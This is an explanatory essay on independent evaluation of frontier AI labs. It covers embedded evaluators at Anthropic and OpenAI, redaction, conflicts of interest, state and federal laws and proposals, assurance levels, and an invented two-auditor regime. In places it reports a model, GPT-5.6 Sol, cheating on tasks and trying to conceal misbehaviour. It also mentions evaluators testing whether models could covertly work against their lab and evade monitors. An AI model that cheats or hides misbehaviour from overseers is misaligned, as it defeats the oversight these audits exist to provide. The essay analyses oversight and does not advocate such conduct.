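Labs offered some evaluators better terms that autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators: METR, the consulting company Accenture, and the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's programme has four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table draws on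 announcements by both labs and their evaluators, some of which Mowshowitz quotes. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the resulting risks | Its conclusions, with non-public evidence subject to redaction |
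| Accenture at Anthropic | Weaknesses under attack, alignment and safeguards | No agreed reporting standard yet |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction; employees' remarks only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Some findings as the work progresses, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
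| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the monitors meant to catch misbehaviour | Its findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its report, subject to redaction and without results on internal-only models |

In both programmes the lab chose its evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must also approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Iran used a similar power to remove some of the most experienced nuclear inspectors. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing the number of staff OpenAI rejects would make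 its veto over staff harder to abuse too.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR, Apollo Research may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company if anyone else approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

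An employee with something worrying to report would therefore have to let OpenAI know that they wanted to speak, only weeks after the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, so some would probably stay silent.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in late September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access for a pilot with OpenAI. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Accepting a weak contract could reflect OpenAI's bargaining power, or it could be a sensible first step. Apollo did at least insist on the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, which it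 calls "meta-transparency".

### What redaction can hide

When METR moved into Anthropic's offices, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed that a lab without a veto can still withhold a great deal. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing confidential details that might help rival labs move faster.

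That reason is plausible. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and competitors would want the details. But it also means that the redactions are heaviest on a subject where the public has a strong interest in the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check whether METR chose a sensible one, so they have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

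Unlike in June, METR had an explicit right to disclose that the lab had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from such a table how much evidence is missing, but not whether that evidence favours the lab.

Suppose half of the evidence about Alder, the invented lab, is unfavourable. If Alder redacts 80% of the unfavourable evidence and 40% of the favourable, two thirds of what it hides is unfavourable. If it redacts 60% of both, half of what it hides is unfavourable. Alder redacts 60% of the evidence in both cases, so the public can't tell them apart. Someone who had read the full report could reveal the difference by publishing the redaction rates for favourable and unfavourable evidence.

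At OpenAI, that reader could be the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee. But the Foundation controls OpenAI, and Enron's experience suggests caution about relying on a company's own board.

Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. Outsiders have almost no other way to learn about these models. Apollo argued in a September article that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, long before a release.

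*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for flaws that attackers could exploit. For other findings, it could let the lab release the model before the public can read the report, so the delay needs a fixed limit.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to standardise these terms in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the standard, quotes clauses that bar the lab from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular kinds of conflict, such as staff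 who also work for the lab or its direct competitors. METR used the checklist in a risk report in May, and Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot.

In September the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which more than 100 people signed. The letter's conditions are stricter than those in the contracts that followed.

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. Labs should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
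- Each lab should host several evaluators with different expertise.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the lab's board and publish their evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process.
- Labs should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue after one.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff.

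The signatories include the head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, both signing in a personal capacity. The rule against other commercial business suits research non-profits like theirs and would exclude many large consulting firms. The people who wrote the rule therefore have something to gain from it, though that doesn't make it a bad rule.

### Business ties at Accenture and Goodfire

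Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on the day the letter came out. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is in charge of the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money, which isn't available yet. Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

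Accenture therefore appears to fail the letter's test on other commercial business. It may also fail Anthropic's own test, under which evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. A firm whose programmers rely on Claude Code arguably depends on Anthropic operationally.

For Accenture as a whole, the fee is probably a smaller worry than its business helping companies and governments deploy AI. If its evaluators found Claude unsafe, Accenture would have to explain the finding to any clients for whom it had installed Claude. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, the fee would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. However, Enron was also only about 1% of Arthur Andersen's business, and Accenture's subsidiary Faculty could depend on this contract much more than Accenture does.

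Goodfire has ties to two labs. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

These ties could bias Goodfire in opposite directions. If Anthropic still owns its shares, a competitor of the audited lab part-owns the auditor and might gain from bad news. Goodfire's other shareholders might want OpenAI to come back with a higher offer. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't bar them from working on the evaluation. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let someone tied to a competing drug maker join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

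Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, because OpenAI's researchers will use it to improve their models. If so, Goodfire's conflicts matter less, but OpenAI shouldn't present the work as independent verification.

### Past jobs, job offers and donors

AEF-1's checklist covers people who work for the lab during the evaluation, so someone who left the lab last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He also gives three examples of what he thinks AEF-1 misses.

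One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. METR's checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the team was working for Anthropic. METR told readers about the job talks in its report's disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them.

The other two examples involve people who had previously worked for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham, whom METR lists among its technical staff, left OpenAI before working on METR's May risk report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of his OpenAI job in the report's checklist. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to its safety document on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

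These cases show gaps in disclosure, but they don't show that anybody softened a finding. Former employees may also judge a lab more harshly than strangers would. A job offer is more troubling than a past job because the lab can still withdraw it. If the offer includes shares, a damaging report could also reduce their value. The simplest remedy is for evaluators to leave an assessment as soon as they start discussing a job with the lab. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols for its embedded programme.

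METR's conflict policy covers more than AEF-1's checklist. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The policy's test, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think.

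Bak-Coleman also traces money from investors in AI companies to the charities they fund, and from those charities to evaluators. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. Its funding comes mainly from donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. A donor who owns shares in a lab but doesn't work there could still give without breaking either rule. Suppose one donor gives Birch, the invented auditor, $2 million a year and owns $500 million of Alder's shares. A report that lowers the share price by 1% loses the donor $5 million, which equals two and a half years of donations. Birch's managers could have this in mind even if the donor never mentions it.

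METR names many of its donors, so readers can look up any of the donors' investments that are public. Private holdings are harder to trace, but a rule could require large donors to declare them.

Some donors may prefer alarming reports. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, and they pay for AI safety work because they fear a catastrophe. A donor might own shares that gain from reassuring news and also support a cause that attracts more money after bad news, so the funding alone isn't enough to tell which way an evaluator would lean.

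Shared funders and staff also make evaluators less independent of one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI has chosen both organisations to examine its models. Agreement between METR and Transluce about OpenAI is weaker evidence than agreement between two organisations with nothing in common, because a shared outlook could lead both to make the same mistake.

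### Future access as a side payment

An auditor that refuses every fee still needs the lab's permission to come back. If *V* is the value of future access to the auditor, and the lab renews it with probability *p*ₘ after a mild report and *p*ₕ after a harsh one, the harsh report costs the auditor

$$V\,(p_m-p_h).$$

Suppose that Birch values another year inside Alder at $5 million because of the research it could publish and the grants it could attract. If the chance of renewal is 90% after a mild report and 60% after a harsh one, an honest, harsh report costs Birch $1.5 million on average. Birch has this incentive to be mild even if Alder offers and threatens nothing. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this influence, and a ban on fees doesn't remove it either.

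Access also works unusually well as a side payment, because a lab can renew it openly and cheaply, and no one else can supply it. Free use of models is another benefit, and METR accepts significant amounts of it from labs for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. In March a thief used up $600,000 of free credits, which gives some idea of how much such gifts can be worth.

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI shows how the timing of contracts can put pressure on an auditor. The six-week pilot starts in early December, so it should end in mid-January. The two organizations intend to begin a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore have to negotiate the second contract while writing its report on the pilot. Nothing suggests that it will soften the report, but the organizations could easily have agreed on the second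 contract before the pilot.

A guaranteed second year would remove the $1.5 million penalty, because Alder would have to readmit Birch whatever Birch wrote, but the pressure would return near the end of that year. The secure funding that the letter calls for doesn't solve the problem, since a well-funded auditor still can't examine a model that the lab won't show it. A lasting solution would take the renewal decision away from the lab, which probably requires a law.

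Labs also need credible auditors, and few exist. A lab that dropped METR right after a harsh report would have to explain why. So far, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face incident after the June report on cheating, and chose it again for the embedded programme in November.

### Findings that embarrassed the labs

METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed after Anthropic responded. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access.

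The second review was also awkward for Anthropic, and it came out in November, shortly before the company's stock-market listing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. According to NPR, the accompanying report on research acceleration worried people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

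These findings are weaker evidence against capture if a captured auditor would often publish something similar. Suppose an independent auditor embarrasses the lab in 60% of its reports and a captured one in 30%. Three embarrassing reports in a row would then raise the chance that the auditor is independent from 50% to 89%. If the captured auditor's rate is instead 50%, because criticism on minor points does the lab little harm, the chance rises only to 63%.

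METR's criticisms were more than minor, but in June and November it still agreed with the labs on the central question. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Both judgements may well be right. Telling a lab to stop a release would be much stronger evidence of an auditor's independence, but an honest auditor can do that only when the evidence supports it.

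Any leniency would be hardest to spot in METR's interpretation of the facts. In the June report, METR called the detection of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour a "reassuring sign" that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR's reasoning is coherent, and it added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. Another team could find the same incidents alarming, and its disagreement would be worth knowing about if it had no ties to OpenAI.

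### How to tell a conflict from bias

A conflict of interest gives a person a reason to be biased, but it doesn't show that their verdict differs from what the evidence supports. Bak-Coleman describes the evaluations as "clearly captured", but the evidence is about the evaluators' relationships, not the accuracy of their reports. The articles make a stronger case about public trust. An accurate auditor is of limited use if nobody believes it, and most people would distrust an oil industry safety inspector who had similar connections.

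Researchers can detect bias when they have many verdicts to compare. In medicine, a Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman cites found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. There are still far too few in-depth audits of leading AI labs for such a comparison. Suppose auditors without ties to a lab find a serious problem in 40% of audits and auditors with ties find one in 20%. Researchers would need about 80 audits of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

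A simple comparison of auditors' findings could also mislead, because labs choose their auditors. If the most careful labs preferred independent auditors, those auditors would find fewer problems and might look more lenient than they are.

A blind test could avoid that difficulty without waiting for 160 audits. Researchers could collect several hundred borderline transcripts from different labs and have evaluators funded by donations, labs and governments all grade the same set. A randomly chosen half of the evaluators would be told which lab each transcript came from. If evaluators are more lenient towards their own client only when they know its name, the relationship is probably influencing them. If a group is more lenient towards every lab even without names, a shared outlook or different training is a more likely cause. The study would need many evaluators as well as many transcripts,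 because grades from only a few people would mostly reflect their individual views.

It would work best on behaviour that evaluators can define precisely, such as cheating. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether advanced AI might try to escape human control, so unbiased evaluators could disagree about it. Scoring rules can also change results greatly. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how cheating was counted. METR followed its standard rule and published the alternatives. An auditor that chose the rule after seeing the results could favour a lab without falsifying anything, so auditors could publish their scoring rules before they begin.

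## How laws and proposals divide trust among auditors

A contract gives an evaluator only as much independence as the lab agrees to. A law can give other parties some of the lab's decisions, such as which auditor to use, who reads the full report and what happens after a bad result. Few of the measures governments had passed or drafted by December 2026 transfer much of this control.

| Measure and status | Who selects and pays the auditor | Who licenses auditors | Who sees and publishes the findings | Sanctions |
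|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, with audits from January 2028 | The lab, but the fee can't depend on the result | Nobody | The lab redacts and publishes the report; the state gets the redacted copy | Fines on the lab of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: law, with standards still to come | Left to the coming standards | A state registry | Left to the coming standards | Unregistered auditors may not work |
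| Virginia HB 797: law ordering a study | Undecided | Possibly a state agency | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord: voluntary | The lab | Nobody | A committee of the lab's board receives reports | None |
| EU code of practice: voluntary, but tied to a binding law | The lab; the European Commission can also appoint its own experts | Nobody | The EU's AI Office receives the lab's report; the lab may publish a summary | Fines under the AI Act |
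| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft in the US Congress | The government would place its own evaluators in labs | Not applicable | A federal regulator | The regulator could block a dangerous model |

### Illinois

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Because companies set their own danger thresholds in these frameworks, one with lax thresholds could pass.

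Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, but the lab can require the auditor to read documents on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, but a lab could also use them to make an audit very difficult.

The lab publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify any redactions it makes. State officials can request the report, but they also get a redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, although nothing in the Act obliges a lab to hand one over. The lab must keep the unredacted version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so investigators could at least compare it with the published one after an accident.

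The Act fines only labs, so an auditor who signs a false report faces no fine under it. A lab that skips its audit faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months would cost about that much or more, so the fine alone gives a lab little reason to comply.

The Act also protects a lab's safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but this clause doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor. It might therefore not protect an employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in a dispute over how he communicated with METR.

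### California, Virginia and the White House accord

Bills in California and Virginia focus on the auditors. According to Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. A registry makes it possible to expel a dishonest auditor, but a lab could still choose the most lenient registered auditor.

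The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force and applies only to the six companies that signed it. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. None of these layers includes a report to the public.

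Stan reports that the labs have since set deadlines of 31 December for hiring their auditors and 31 January for having minimum standards for their technical controls in place. A lab may therefore negotiate the auditor's task before it has decided what its controls must achieve.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is fair. A lab could satisfy the accord by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, as Arthur Andersen had helped design Enron's partnerships.

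### The EU code and the SAFE AI Act

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary. Signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but that the code doesn't define these in practice. They suggest that the three correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Their interpretation would give evaluators a concrete standard to demand, but it doesn't bind the Commission.

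The code also makes an exception for labs that search early and still can't find a qualified independent evaluator. They may proceed without one if they allow for the extra uncertainty. The exception is realistic, but it gives labs some reason to define "qualified" narrowly. As a fallback, the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

The SAFE AI Act would take the choice of evaluator away from labs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A lab couldn't threaten such an evaluator with the loss of a contract, but the public would depend heavily on a single government.

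### Four levels of assurance

These texts all use words such as "audit" or "evaluation" for checks of very different depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels so that readers know which kinds of failure an audit could have missed. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
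| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, test logs and staff interviews | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, records and relevant staff | Collusion among several parties; sabotaged monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise visits and several separate teams | Entirely new tricks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

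They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. OpenAI's embedded programme does not meet level 3, which requires access to all relevant staff, because Apollo Research can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved.

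At level 3, somebody other than the lab pays, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is "honest and competent". One honest auditor is enough only if that auditor sees the problem and can report it without anyone's permission. But a lead auditor coordinates many subcontractors, each of which may see only part of the lab. Suppose each organisation has an independent 20% chance of staying silent. If three of them see a finding and each can report it alone, it stays hidden 0.8% of the time. If one subcontractor sees it and must report through the lead auditor, it stays hidden 36% of the time, because either of them can suppress it. Level 3 would therefore be much safer if every subcontractor could report directly to the oversight body.

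The assumption also doesn't deal with capture. A captured auditor can be competent and entirely sincere, so it might count as the honest one.

Level 4 is for cases where stakeholders expect the lab to cheat at any opportunity. It adds several independently selected audit teams with "no shared dependencies". The auditors also take apart some of the lab's hardware to look for tampering, make surprise visits, offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power or thefts, and attack their own verification tools to find weaknesses.

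This protects better against collusion, but AI evaluators currently share funders, advisers and testing firms, so teams without such ties would be hard to find. Giving each team full access would also raise the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues list an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography among the remaining weaknesses at level 4, and such a flaw is no longer hypothetical after Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement in December 2026.

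One of their simpler rules would be useful at any level. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditing standards allow. The lab then can't improve its report by withholding a bad record, but it needs a quick, fair way to dispute the conclusion, since some refusals will protect genuine secrets.

### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's recent loss of board members and staff shows that a government can also weaken such a body, so the law should set the new body's budget and minimum number of inspections.

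They suggest that philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies fund public assessments of the auditors until such a body exists. Money from AI companies would recreate the original conflict of interest, because an assessor that depended on that money might hesitate to call the companies' preferred auditors weak.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* makes a similar case for accreditors, which would confirm that auditors are qualified and follow the same rules. Fathom, a non-profit, has campaigned for independent verification organisations. It quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, on how hard it is for clients to tell which auditors can do the work. Accreditation would help clients avoid incompetent auditors, but it is weaker evidence that a particular report is honest. Arthur Andersen was licensed when it approved Enron's accounts, as was EY when it approved Wirecard's.

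In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider outside auditors, who have no contract with the company they audit. They recommend a national incident reporting system, which would help decide what to audit, and an oversight board that certifies auditors. Certified auditors would have a legal right of access, and a lab couldn't punish them by refusing to renew a contract. They also argue that audits are unlikely to hold companies to account unless something obliges the companies to respond.

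Their model suits audits of how a public system treats its users, because many outsiders can examine such a system without doing much harm. It is riskier when auditors handle weights or working methods for bypassing a safeguard, since each additional certified outsider with access makes a leak more likely. A law could give outsiders broad rights to test public systems and restrict the most dangerous material to a few auditors whom the lab doesn't choose.

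### Verifying agreements between countries

An agreement between countries can't rely on one trusted auditor of auditors, because each side will suspect the other's candidate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks on data centres with thousands of advanced chips. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A country might use these checks to confirm that a rival hasn't widely deployed a powerful model before anyone has evaluated its risks.

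Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, a violation escapes detection 1.6% of the time. If one manufacturer supplies the chips and both kinds of monitoring device, and a hidden fault can defeat all three, those three layers protect little more than one would, and the chance of escape rises to about 6%. Whistleblowers are valuable because a chip flaw doesn't affect them, although a government that frightens its engineers could silence many of them at once.

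Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse of power. A network that monitors how every large data centre uses its chips would appeal to any government that wanted to control AI for its own ends.

### An illustrative regime

This invented regime combines the separate ideas so that they are easier to judge. Alder is again the lab, and Birch and Cedar are its auditors.

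1. A public audit office draws Birch and Cedar at random from a licensed pool. Their three-year terms overlap, so Alder never has two newcomers at once. The office pays them from a levy on all labs.
2. Alder's weights stay on its premises. The auditors test the model there on Alder's machines and take away only their notes and reports.
3. Birch and Cedar write separate reports. Either can take a finding straight to the regulator, which decides on releases and is independent of the audit office.
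4. A university group that accepts no money from labs repeats one audit in five. Nobody knows which audits it will pick until the day it starts.
5. Alder can propose redactions. An independent reviewer reads the full report, rules on them within 14 days and publishes how many favourable and unfavourable passages were removed.

Paying auditors centrally is modeled on the Gujarat trial. Illinois provides a limited precedent for the levy, because it will charge large labs for the state's cost of running its Act, but not for the audits.

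The next table uses invented figures to compare this regime with a single auditor that the lab chooses. In this example, any party with the full findings has a 2% chance of leaking them. An auditor has a 30% chance of honestly mistaking a dangerous model for an acceptable one and a 20% chance of agreeing to hide a finding. A test environment has a 2% chance of a fault that hides the danger. The same probabilities apply to the back-checker. A regime succeeds if the regulator receives at least one accurate report.

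| Failure | One auditor | The regime, if failures are independent | The regime, if one cause affects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaks the findings | 2% | 8% | 2%, but all leak together |
| Everyone misjudges the danger | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| Everyone hides the finding | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Faulty tests mislead everyone | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |

### How the regime stands up

The auditor can't leak the weights, because it never has a copy. A thief who steals Birch's laptop can't query the model either, unlike the thief who used METR's key for three weeks. Prompts that defeat Alder's filters could still leak, and the regime adds to the risk by sending full reports to the regulator and the reviewer. If the reports identify each prompt by number and the text stays on site, neither recipient holds the prompts and the risk falls from 8% to about 4%. Auditors could still leak what they remember,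 particularly if their next assignment is at a rival lab.

If only Birch is captured, Cedar's separate report may contradict it. Back-checks reduce the chance that everyone misses the danger only from 9% to 8%, because they cover one audit in five and the back-checker can make the same mistake. The protection disappears if Birch, Cedar and the university group all share Alder's outlook. The office could reduce that risk by sometimes including graders from another field who don't know which lab they are judging. The regulator also needs a rule for conflicting reports, such as requiring a third opinion before release. Otherwise, it can choose the milder report.

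Collusion is harder because Alder has to silence two auditors and can't predict the back-check. But it knows who both auditors are for years. In the earlier example, hiding a finding was worth $500 million to Alder, and an auditor received 20% of what Alder spent. Even if each auditor could earn $30 million by reporting the finding, Alder could match that by spending $150 million on each. The regime therefore fails if Alder is willing to spend $300 million to bribe both.

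It would help if each auditor's employees also had the right to report individually. If 20 people know of the finding and each could earn $6 million by revealing it, silence would cost Alder $600 million, more than Alder would save. If only three people know, silence would cost $90 million, so the auditors should record serious findings where the whole team can see them. Like any other bounty, rewards this large would need protection against invented findings, such as a requirement that others can reproduce the flaw.

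A captured audit office couldn't rig the lottery if it had to use a public source of random numbers, and it wouldn't see the findings or decide on releases. It could still fill the licensed pool with lenient auditors, expel critical ones or fail to start the back-checks, as happened in Gujarat. The law should therefore set the share of audits to back-check, let rejected auditors appeal to a court, and give the regulator its own budget. These separations may offer little protection if the same minister controls the office, the regulator and the redaction reviewer.

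The regime's design is flawed because Birch, Cedar and the university group all test the model on machines from a shared vendor, Alder itself. Alder could show all three a tamer model, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation. The audit office should own the test machines, choose them at random from a larger batch and keep them at a guarded site on Alder's premises. Birch and Cedar should also use different testing software. Secure enclaves could hide their questions from Alder, but Brundage and colleagues note that a trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute has so far covered only small systems that nobody uses commercially.

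### Cost, expertise and delay

Suppose each auditor costs $5 million a year, the back-checks average $1 million per lab, and the office and reviewer cost another $2 million. The regime then costs $13 million per lab, or $78 million for the accord's six signatories. For a company at Illinois' $500 million revenue threshold, $13 million is 2.6% of revenue, a heavy burden. Desai warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. A levy proportional to revenue would shift most of the bill to the largest labs, and labs with less capable models could have a level 1 audit.

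Evaluators are scarcer than funding. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each. Two teams of that size for each of six labs would require 72 evaluators, not counting back-checks. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" today. People may also stay out of the field because nobody knows who would be liable if a model passed an audit and then caused harm.

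Fathom also points out that the necessary skills are split between traditional auditors, who understand independence and evidence, and technical researchers, who understand how AI systems fail. The regime depends on Birch and Cedar being able to contradict each other. If Birch were a technical team and Cedar an accounting firm, the pair would have a wider range of skills, but neither could easily dispute the other's findings. With so few experts, it would probably be better to start with two technical teams at each of the two or three most advanced labs than to put a single team at each of the six.

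Birch and Cedar work at the same time, so the second auditor need not delay a release. The back-checks and redaction review need not delay one either, but a third opinion does. If the auditors disagree in 15% of cases and resolving the dispute takes four weeks, the average delay is about four days. But a lab whose release is disputed waits the full four weeks, and if a rival launches in that time, the regulator will face pressure to waive the rule when it matters most.

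Annual audits can be too infrequent, because a lab may release and retire several models between them. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the system changes, with continuous monitoring for parts that change daily. More frequent checks are useful only if the tests are good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building tests that reliably measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult" and that there is little agreement about the key risks.

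### When everyone relies on someone else

When an audit involves two auditors as well as a back-checker and a regulator, each can assume that another will catch the problem, as in a joint financial audit. The accord has the same risk, because the directors may rely on the external auditor, who may rely on the internal team.

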